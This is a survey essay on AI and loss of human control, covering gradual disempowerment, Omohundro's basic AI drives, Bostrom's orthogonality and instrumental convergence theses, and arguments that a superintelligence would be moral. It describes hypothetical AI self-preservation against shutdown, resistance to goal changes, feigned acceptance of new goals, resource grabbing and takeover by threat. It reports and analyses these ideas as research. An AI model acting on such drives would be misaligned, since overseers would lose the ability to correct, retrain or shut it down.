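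On this definition, asking whether humans are in control makes little sense without specifying which humans, and of what. A driver who skids loses control of the truck, but if it crashes, the delivery company can send another and still deliver the goods. Chin and colleagues conclude that people have been losing control in limited ways for as long as they have had goals, and that they often get it back. Klarna, a payments company, replaced much of its customer service with an AI system that it said did the work of 700 people. The service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company promised to rehire staff. Klarna lost control of its service without a superintelligence being involved, and the AI did not gain the control that the company lost.

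People who say humanity has lost control of technology may mean that no individual directs it, that no group does, or that nobody could reverse its development.

Almost everything in a modern economy runs without any individual steering it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cup of coffee, which depends on farmers, scientists, transport workers and baristas, most of them working for their own reasons. Nobody is in charge of the whole process, but people in rich countries can buy coffee whenever they want it. A lack of individual control can therefore be harmless.

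The ozone treaty is a clear counterexample to the more worrying claim that no group steers technology. Scientists found that chemicals called CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer. Governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering. Chin and colleagues treat this as a case of humanity as a whole observing, deciding and acting, which Lee had called absurd. The treaty also counts against Ellul's view that no outside standard can limit technique.

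A defender of Ellul could reply that the ozone problem was unusually easy. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and substitutes were available, so people could give up the chemicals without giving up their refrigerators. AI looks like a harder problem. In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports that, according to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did. Russell called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each company gains by carrying on whatever the others do, even if all would prefer a general halt. By this account, no group controls the pace of AI development, but an enforceable agreement could change that.

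The power grid shows what it might mean for nobody to be able to reverse course. If a country shut down its grid for good, its water pumps, hospitals and food supply would soon fail, and a great many people would die. In that sense, a country cannot give up electricity. But engineers can rebuild a grid piece by piece while it is running. Britain began generating public electricity from coal in 1882 and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Although people in Britain cannot do without the grid, they can still change what powers it, who owns it and what rules its owners must follow.

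Sienicki and Sienicki likewise point out that dependence does not necessarily disempower people. Human dependence on the coffee trade or the power grid is not close to a permanent loss of human influence.

### Gradual disempowerment through the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could bring about such a loss, but they start from almost the opposite view to Ellul's. They think that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence these systems deliberately, for example when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to work, so they tend to collapse if they fail to meet people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, and that people underestimate it because they have never seen a society without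 it. If they are right, AI would remove the main reason people have kept as much control as they have, rather than complete a loss that began long ago.

They begin with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. People can get companies to make what they want because they have money, and most of them earn it by doing useful work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on close human supervision will lose business to companies that don't. Wages would then make up a shrinking share of the economy.

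In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might still live comfortably on investments or welfare payments while the economy increasingly served the purposes of AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, people could not meet even their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom Joy quoted in 2000, had already predicted that competition between robot industries would push the prices of these resources beyond human reach. Moravec thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output.

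The argument about culture is that AI systems that write, recommend and exchange ideas among themselves could keep a harmful belief going without human believers. Until now every belief and custom has needed people to pass it on, so a belief that destroyed the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. *Memetic Capture* argues that the whole process would start in culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state.

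States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even selfish rulers a reason to educate their subjects and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI systems as police would need its citizens even less. Human police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an automated force might remove that protection. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and stopped protests before they began.

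Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems would correct each other. If the state replaced lost wages with an income paid out of AI profits, they argue, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. All this could happen even if no AI sought power and each one did exactly what its owner asked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the process could begin before AI replaces workers. Teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

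The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. The account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, organise and fight over it, so AI's development might branch or reverse. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who argued that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

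Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, and their account of how companies could use their wealth gives good reasons to think it would be difficult, but does not show that it would fail. The comparison with oil states also gives some grounds for hope, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, Norway still taxes its workers and needs them, so its example cannot show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody. The timing of resistance would matter a great deal, because people can strike and withhold taxes only while someone needs their work, and they would lose that power as their reasons to resist grew stronger.

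### Willing servants

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would not need to enslave people. He imagines an AI that decides to make humans its minions by convincing them that it serves them. It would have them build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths, carry phones everywhere and connect their weapons to AI. Stock writes that people would say they could never fall for such a trick, but that they are already doing all these things. He asks why any AI would want to get rid of such cheap and devoted servants.

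Stock's list shows that people are doing much of what a scheming AI would want, but not that they are working for one. Construction workers build data centres for wages, and companies pay them because they expect a profit. If the profits disappeared, the building would stop, even if more data centres would benefit AI. A servant has to put the master's purposes ahead of their own when the two conflict. Without that condition, a gardener would count as a servant of the roses. Stock's reassurance, like Butler's, would last only as long as the machines needed people.

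Stock, who does not accept doomsday scenarios, also describes how an AI with that goal could destroy humanity. It would wait a century while people came to rely on it for transport, trade, factories and homes, and then switch itself off. The AI itself would carry out the shutdown that Kaczynski had imagined people would not dare to attempt. People would depend on the AI completely, but it would not rule them at the end, because it would no longer exist. Dependence gives an AI the power to harm people, but to rule them it would have to use that power to make them obey.

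A problem with the claim that technology already rules humanity is that subjugation, in the strict sense, requires a master who can give orders and want obedience. A power grid or a market can do neither, because it has no aims. Ellul often wrote as though technique had a will of its own, but Heystee explains that he did not mean it literally.

Ellul's defenders can reply that people are no freer just because nobody intended their situation. A farmer who loses the farm when prices collapse is as badly off as one whose landlord seizes it. That is a good reason to take disempowerment seriously even without a master, but it does not make disempowerment slavery. AI could make the difference smaller, because some AI systems may have goals in a way that markets and grids do not. If such systems ran the grid, they could threaten to cut off the power, much as Colossus threatened to launch its missiles.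 Existing dependence would make such a takeover easier, but whether an AI would attempt it depends on its goals.

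## The view that values decide the outcome, 2001 to 2014

Between 2001 and 2014, a small group of researchers argued that early stories were a poor guide to real AI because the machines in them often want what a person in their place would want, such as power, revenge or freedom. The researchers expected a dangerous AI to be an indifferent optimiser, a system that takes whatever actions best promote its goal and considers people only when they help or hinder it. In their view, the outcome depends on what an AI values as well as on what it can do, and most AI safety researchers still start from that assumption.

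### Human motives in machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that later became MIRI, set out much of this view in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In one example, someone punches an AI on the nose. A person would want to hit back, a reflex that protected human ancestors by deterring attackers. A young AI would have no such reflex, and might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. To think of retaliating, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that people avoid hitting those who hit back, and that avoiding further punches would serve its goals. Yudkowsky thought it would usually find that hitting a human caused more trouble than it was worth.

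Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to selfishness and rebellion. Human goals centre on the self because natural selection favoured creatures that looked after themselves and their relatives. An AI that nobody had given selfish goals would have none to suppress. Humans also evolved to resent a master, because their ancestors competed for rank within their tribes. He therefore thought it absurd to expect an AI to secretly resent its owners and rebel against them.

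He still thought AI could be dangerous. He imagined an AI that controls a city's traffic and whose only final goal is reducing congestion. It might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Unlike Čapek's robot Radius, who wanted to be master over people, the traffic controller would have no hostility towards them and no desire to rule them.

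Yudkowsky also mentioned that a fairly stupid AI might hit back because it had read about people doing so. That exception matters more now that companies train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of anger, ambition and revolt. Such a system might pick up human motives, or learn to imitate them, without having evolved through natural selection.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), explained why people make this mistake so easily. Humans predict one another by imagining themselves in each other's place. This works because human brains are much alike, and for most of history every powerful intelligence that anyone met was another human. In *The Matrix*, even the machines' calm Agent Smith eventually shows disgust with humanity, with the same facial expression a human would use.

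He cited a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told some people stories about God and told others the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to describe God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time, although they had said they believed otherwise. People showed the same tendency with Uncomp, though less strongly. The experiment shows that people imagine a computer with human limits even when they know it doesn't have them. It is weaker evidence that they also give it human motives, because it did not test for that.

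Yudkowsky's best-known illustration uses old science fiction magazine covers that showed giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists found the women attractive and apparently never asked whether a giant insect would. Yudkowsky imagined an artist replying that advanced aliens would notice how pleasantly soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to make that change. Likewise, people who expect a superintelligence to discover that power or kindness is worth having need to explain why it would care about the discovery.

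### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a harmless goal would not be enough to make an AI harmless, even if the AI had no human motives. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to share certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's main example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in 2008, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to do that. More computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to break into other machines, copy itself onto them and take whatever resources it can. Omohundro compared its behaviour with that of "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

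Omohundro also argued that AI systems would become more single-minded as they improved themselves. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They could travel in circles forever, spending money on each trip without ending up better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid such traps only by acting as if it gave every outcome a score, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average score, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Omohundro thought that competition slowly pushes people and animals towards this kind of consistency, but that an AI able to inspect its own design would look for every such weakness in advance.

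That conclusion is probably too strong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later pointed out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities loses money only if somebody clever offers it the right series of bets. If it doesn't expect to meet such a person, it may have better uses for its time than making all its beliefs consistent.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects on more basic grounds that a chess program could not try to stop someone from unplugging it, however much computing power it had. The program searches through chess positions, which don't include being unplugged, and its goal has no meaning outside them.

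The objection is right about ordinary chess programs, which have played far better than any human for years and have never defended their power supply. But Omohundro had in mind a robot that can predict how its actions will affect the world, and whose goal concerns games played in that world. Such a robot would predict that being switched off would reduce how much chess it plays. The comparison suggests that great skill at a task is not enough to produce these drives, and that a system must also understand its own situation and choose actions for their long-term results.

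*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces Omohundro's point to the observation that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay switched on. Omohundro thought a child could understand this, though adults in his audiences had sometimes stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him about it. The paper reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained it to friends.

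### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, gave these ideas their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought them to a much wider public. His orthogonality thesis describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". As on a graph, a position on one axis doesn't restrict the position on the other, so in principle an AI with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible.

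Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Some philosophers would say that an agent with absurd goals cannot be fully rational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational, but the man might still be very good at planning, for example at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom's thesis concerns only this practical skill, because it determines what an agent can do to the world.

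The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also stressed that a combination of intelligence and goal could be logically possible without being easy to build.

The oldest argument for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Two people may both know that a river is full of trout, but only the one who likes fishing will fetch a rod. Hume wrote that it was not "contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger. If he was right, greater intelligence would give an AI more accurate beliefs without giving it any particular desires.

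Some philosophers reject this argument because they think that moral knowledge motivates anyone who has it. Bostrom replied that his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An AI might have other desires strong enough to outweigh any belief that motivates by itself. It might be very good at planning without ever acquiring such beliefs. Or its mind might be so unlike a human one that it contained nothing much like beliefs or desires.

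In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky put the argument in terms of the questions an agent has to answer. An AI that makes paperclips needs to know how many paperclips each plan would produce, and which plan would produce the most. These are questions of fact, and the answers don't depend on whether paperclips are worth having. A factory manager working for a bonus would ask the same questions. The AI could answer all of them correctly without considering what is good.

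The design-space argument starts from the number of possible minds. Human minds differ only slightly from one another, but Yudkowsky suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. If a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds of that size, and anyone who claims that no mind could have a certain goal is making a claim about all of them.

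This argument is weak by itself. A longer version of the same article, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, points out that the same reasoning would show that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may exist, but they would probably be bad at engineering, because their predictions would keep failing. A desire for paperclips involves no prediction that could fail, so it need not handicap an agent in the same way. But that reply relies on Hume's distinction between beliefs and desires, and the size of the design space adds little to it.

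In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, tried to show how much anyone who rejected the thesis would have to accept. He began by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, no agent could make much use of a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down. So he defended the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

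Anyone who denies this has to claim that there is some goal, which Armstrong called G, that no efficient agent in the real world could have. It would follow that a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources could not create an efficient agent with goal G, and neither could a determined human society with a million years to try. No system of rewards could train an agent to pursue G, and no environment could make one evolve. A human society could not pursue G effectively either, a claim that Armstrong thought went against everything known about human nature.

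A critic might accept that such agents could exist in theory but deny that people could ever build a superintelligent one. Armstrong argued that this critic would have to believe all of the following:

- Someone with goal G could build a superintelligence, but never one that shared the goal.
- G could not arise by accident, through a programming error or an ambiguous instruction.
- Nobody could build an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions, or redirect an AI's planning ability to new ends.
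- A superintelligence could always trick its overseers, no matter how careful they were.
- People could not get an AI to take useful steps towards G and then switch it off, even if it would take the same steps when left running.
- Every AI would come to care about the real world for its own sake, so nobody could give it goals in a game and trade progress in the game for its help.
- No other trick for controlling an AI's goals would work either.

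The point about oracles is the most persuasive. If an oracle existed, its owner could connect it to an ordinary AI with goal G. The ordinary AI would query the oracle about the result of each possible action and choose the one that best served G. Together they would act as a superintelligence with goal G. To rule this out, a critic has to explain why only systems with approved goals could get accurate predictions.

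Armstrong's list is a good argument against the view that intelligence makes certain goals impossible, but a much weaker one against the milder view that it makes some goals more common than others. Some doctors smoke, for example, but so few do that it is reasonable to expect any given doctor not to. Armstrong wrote that his arguments could not prove the thesis for AI systems that people could build, though he thought they made it more likely.

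### Possible, easy and likely

People often use the orthogonality thesis to support claims that go well beyond it. Yudkowsky distinguished a weak form of the thesis from a strong one with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. Humans would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. They would still remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it led to better paperclip factories.

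In its weak form, the thesis is only that some possible agent would do all this without payment, because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that the agent would need no blind spot or extra complication to keep it interested in paperclips, and that it could be just as clever and efficient as the people the aliens were paying. If so, it would in principle be no harder to build than an agent with any other goal that was equally easy to work towards.

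The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. An agent might remain devoted to paperclips only if it were unable to reflect on how pointless they are, and that inability might make it less intelligent in other ways. Some designs also restrict what an agent can care about. Yudkowsky gave the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical AI that can pursue only goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal.

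In comments on the Arbital article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to giving the orthogonality thesis a probability of 99%. He took seriously the possibility that only some goals would remain stable in a powerful AI, perhaps because trainers can check what a system does with its own inputs more easily than what it does to the outside world. But he thought concern for human values was less likely to be stable than concern for paperclips. If the thesis is wrong, it may therefore be wrong in a way that makes AI more dangerous.

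Any claim about the goals that training will produce in practice is separate from orthogonality. Even the strong form of orthogonality concerns only the goals an AI could have, so it gives no probability that a real AI will want paperclips, power, or human happiness.

Developers try to build systems that people will want to use, rather than picking goals at random. So the fact that most possible goals leave no room for human welfare does not show that an AI will almost certainly have a harmful one. But developers may fail to give an AI the goal they intended. Armstrong noted that the result could then be almost anything, so a failure gives no reason to expect the AI to end up with some other decent goal.

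Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, because the first goal is much simpler to specify. This is a claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it. His claim made most sense for an AI whose programmers write its goal into the code. Developers now mostly shape AI systems through training, and a simple goal is not obviously easier to produce that way than a complicated one that resembles the training material.

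Yudkowsky drew two more modest conclusions from the thesis. People can build a kind AI, but they can also try and fail. If they fail, they cannot count on the AI to become kind by itself.

### Goals that different agents would share

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, implies that some of a superintelligence's behaviour may be predictable even if it could want almost anything. He argued that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. He thought this prediction would become more reliable as agents became more intelligent, because they would be better at recognising what was useful to them.

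Bostrom took the basic idea from Omohundro but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that a person might resist by willpower. Most people file their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost everything else they want to do, but nobody says they have a drive to file them. An AI might protect itself for a similar reason, without fearing death.

An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent survives. But survival is useful only as far as it serves the goal. A guided missile does its job by destroying itself, and a program that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any one copy.

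Self-improvement is useful because better reasoning helps with most tasks. Omohundro doubted that programmers could prevent it by making an AI averse to changing its own code, since the AI might build another machine to do the forbidden computations. Bostrom noted that intelligence also has drawbacks, and that an agent with good advisers may need less of its own. The larva of the sea squirt needs less once it has attached itself permanently to a suitable rock, and it then digests part of its brain. Better technology is similarly useful, provided that it is worth the resources needed to develop it.

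Finally, almost any project uses matter, energy, space and time. People often collect wealth for status, but Bostrom thought a superintelligence with nobody to impress would still have reason to want more than a modest supply of computers. More resources would let it think faster, keep backups and build defences. Self-copying spacecraft would let it collect material from distant stars using little more than the resources needed to build the first one.

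An AI with a very limited goal might still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring equipment to check again. It would do so only if it had nothing better to do and didn't have to give up anything it valued.

Bostrom allowed for other exceptions too. An agent without advanced technology may use more resources expanding than it gains, and one that arrives late may find that its rivals already own everything. He admitted that nobody yet understood how these arguments would apply to several superintelligences. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since tested parts of the thesis in formal models.

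### Why an AI might refuse a better goal

Bostrom's list of instrumental goals also includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, which matters most for anyone who hopes to correct a dangerous AI. Suppose an AI's only final goal is to make paperclips, and its programmers want to replace that goal with human welfare. The AI has a reason to resist, because it predicts that it will make a million paperclips if it keeps its present goal but only a thousand if it accepts the new one, since people have a limited use for paperclips.

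An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would judge a proposed change to that goal by how many paperclips would result. If keeping the goal would produce a million and changing it would produce a thousand, the AI would refuse. It might fully understand that people would be better off if it agreed, and predict that it would be pleased with its new goal afterward, but neither would change its decision, because neither leads to more paperclips.

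By the same reasoning, an AI with good goals would try to keep them. Yudkowsky imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he does not want anyone to be killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it. An AI that really cared about people would likewise refuse to become a paperclip maker. An AI may resist smaller changes too. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to care about checkers as well.

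Resisting is not always the best way to protect a goal, however. If the programmers scrap any AI they catch resisting, a failed attempt will produce no paperclips. Resisting would then produce, on average, a million paperclips multiplied by the chance of success, while giving in would produce a thousand. An AI that cared only about the average result would resist if its chance of success were better than 1 in 1,000. But if the programmers offered a compromise under which it would still make 600,000 paperclips, it would resist only if its chance were better than 60%.

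Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI would have less reason to start a conflict if it were not confident of defeating humanity. Its choice would depend on how much it expected to gain from cooperating compared with fighting. Such an AI might still pretend to accept a new goal and wait until its chances improved.

Omohundro and Bostrom both described cases where an agent would choose to change its final goals. It might make keeping promises a final goal, and let others inspect its code to confirm this, so that they would be willing to trade with it. It might drop part of a complicated goal that used a lot of memory and would probably never matter. Or it might already have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming more compassionate, and change its goals to fit.

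Humans do not guard their goals very carefully. People choose to have children even though they expect that loving them will change their priorities. Bostrom suggested that people may let their values drift partly because they do not know exactly what they value. If training gives an AI similarly vague and conflicting goals, it may not defend them as firmly as the paperclip maker does. The argument that an AI would protect its goals applies most clearly to one that has a definite goal, can foresee the effect of changing it, and cares about results in the distant future.

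### Indifference and the anthill

If Bostrom's two theses are right, great ability does not make an AI cruel or kind. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would be indifferent to people. As long as people run the power stations that supply it, cooperating with them may be the best way to calculate more digits. If it came to expect to calculate more digits without people, Bostrom wrote, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Its opportunities would have changed, but its goal could be the same. People are also possible threats to it, and they are made of matter that it could use.

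Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2001, arguing that any AI of roughly human ability has a reason to stay on good terms with people, whether it wants to help them, exterminate them or do something unrelated, such as build a 200-foot cheesecake. But the reason lasts only while people can help it or harm it. Butler had said the same about the kindness of his machines. People would be safe with a much more powerful AI only if it cared about them even when it gained nothing by doing so.

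An AI with the same abilities but different values could protect people. An AI that can design a deadly virus could probably also design a vaccine, and one that understands people well enough to deceive them could also notice when someone else is deceiving them. It would have much the same instrumental goals. Like the chess robot, a superintelligence that wanted to cure diseases would look for more computers and try to stop criminals from switching it off. Good intentions are not enough, though, if they are slightly wrong. Williamson's humanoids cared about human safety more than anything else, and they left people with nothing to do.

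The best-known popular version of this view comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared a superintelligent AI to engineers whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill. He used the comparison in a 2015 Reddit Q&A to explain why he thought the real risk of AI "isn't malice but competence".

A real dam shows how much depends on values. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the completion of the Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish protected by law. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam from that law, and its builders flooded the valley. They were equally able to flood it in both years, but after the exemption the people in charge no longer had to give the fish as much weight.

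The anthill comparison is misleading in one respect. Ants did not build the engineers and cannot switch them off, so the engineers can safely ignore them. People would start out with a good deal of control over an AI, and it could not ignore them until it had escaped that control. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that is indifferent to people and may kill them either as a side effect or as a step towards another goal. An AI that needed to overcome human opposition might study people closely, flatter them, bargain with them or threaten them. Even with no desire to rule people, it might do so for a time if that were the surest way to stop them from interfering.

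## The argument that a superintelligence would be moral, 2010 to 2026

If intelligence and final goals can vary independently, as Bostrom claims, an AI could understand ethics better than any philosopher and still turn people into paperclips. Many people find this hard to believe because they expect anything so intelligent to see that it was doing wrong and stop. Myers and Everett suggest in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that people often tacitly assume a more intelligent machine would be more moral.

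Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. This view is called moral realism.
2. A superintelligence would discover these moral truths.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them.
4. They forbid enslaving or exploiting people.

If all four premises are true, a superintelligence would not enslave anyone, whatever goals its makers gave it. People rarely state the premise about slavery because it seems obvious. Häggström (2021) called the other three together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Häggström was sceptical of it, and remarked on how benign the universe would have to be if its laws guaranteed that every sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would work for good.

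An older version of the argument comes from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that acting wrongly was a failure of reason. Someone who borrows money on a false promise, for example, relies on a general trust in promises that would vanish if everyone did the same. On this view, a fully rational being would be fully moral. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered what this would mean for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. If more intelligent machines are also more rational in Kant's sense, each generation would be more moral than the last, leading to a "morality explosion".

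Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view that a perfectly rational agent could want anything. Kant's idea of reason may already include morality, in which case a machine could be brilliant at science and planning without having that kind of reason. But Chalmers was not certain. Writers on AI tend to imagine a machine whose goals are separate from its reasoning, and he thought it was not obvious that every AI, or the human mind, works like that. He also saw a drawback if Kant was right, because a machine that could reject bad values as irrational might also reject the values people had tried to give it.

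### Whether an intelligent machine would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the usual case for danger from AI to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accepted both premises but argued that "intelligence" means something different in each, so the two together don't show that AI is dangerous.

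General intelligence, the kind people have, includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. Instrumental intelligence is only skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, but that only instrumental intelligence is compatible with every goal, since an agent with general intelligence could think about a bad goal and give it up.

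Müller and Cannon's main example is a program that plays Go. Existing Go programs, like ordinary chess programs, endanger nobody. To become dangerous, a program would have to look beyond the board and realise, for instance, that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon listed such thoughts alongside others that people who warn about AI seem to think it could not have, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They asked why a mind that could have the dangerous thoughts should be unable to have the moral ones. A human playing chess against a child can decide to let the child win.

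Müller and Cannon also considered how the case for danger might be repaired. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, so the AI has nothing to think about, but they would have to defend that view openly. Or they could say that an AI might know its goal was wrong and have no motivation to change it, but Müller and Cannon thought this would take a good deal of argument. They accepted that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

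Häggström replied that the AI could consider all these thoughts but would not accept them all as true. Intelligence helps an agent reject false claims as well as accept true ones, so a more intelligent AI would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. To an AI that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it if both lead to the same number of wins. The AI could also use "better" to mean "causes less suffering" and agree that killing everyone would be worse, but it would have no reason to care.

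*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online debate about existential risk ("xrisk") between Müller and Cannon and their readers, includes a thought experiment that helps show what such a mind might be like. In it, a man is convinced that someone has locked the rest of humanity in secret prisons and put him in a simulation, where the people he meets are unconscious characters. If white wins a certain game of Go, everyone will go free, and if black wins, everyone will be tortured forever. He would bribe the character playing black without hesitation. He could still think about whether this was an honourable way to win, but he wouldn't care, because the fate of humanity matters to him far more.

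The reader who proposed this example added that an AI might ask whether Go was important only after it had destroyed all life and spent 30 million years proving theorems about the game.

Müller and Cannon are right that an AI able to take over the world could probably think about its goals, but the case for danger is compatible with this. It requires only that an AI with general intelligence could have a bad goal and keep it. Whether the AI would keep the goal depends on whether moral thinking would motivate it to change. When asked why a paperclip-making AI could not simply realise that something else was worthier, Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this answer was partly circular, because it assumes that final goals can be stable, which the critics doubt.

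### Goals that an AI learns from people

Petersen (2016) argued in *Superintelligence as superethical* that the way an AI would have to acquire its goals might make it moral. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips only 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that can never hold any paper because the AI has used up all the paper and all the people. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

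People seem to be able to learn new final goals. When Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to prefer good cheer to money, readers think he has learned something about what is worth wanting. Yet such learning sounds impossible, because if an agent changes its final goal for a reason, that reason seems to have been its real goal all along, and without a reason the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen suggested that an agent can learn a final goal by looking for coherence, which means adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond question.

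An AI that did this would have to decide whose goals to include. Because software can copy and rewrite itself, the AI would find no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor. It would also find no sharp line between itself and the humans who made it, so it would treat their intentions as part of its own goal. For example, it would make paperclips that hold paper, because that is what they wanted. Its makers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the AI would end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals. Petersen thought that moral reasoning might simply be this kind of reconciliation.

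Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be moral at about 30%. Petersen's argument does not apply to a superintelligence whose goal is simple enough to write down in full, such as making objects of a certain alloy, shape and size, if a superintelligence could have such a goal.

An agent that knows where its goals came from is also unlikely to adopt the purposes behind them. Natural selection gave people sexual desire because it led to children, yet people who understand this still use contraception. The lack of a sharp line between oneself and others also does not show how far an agent's concern should reach. Two things can differ clearly without a sharp line between them, as day and night do.

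Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence is never free of values in practice. Knowledge and values evolved together in animals because both helped them to survive. An animal notices food, danger and places to hide rather than seeing a neutral picture of its surroundings. Any intelligence needs such a filter, because the world offers too many possibilities to examine one by one. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows around 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Heylighen thinks an AI that judged everything by its effect on paperclip production would never finish working out what to do.

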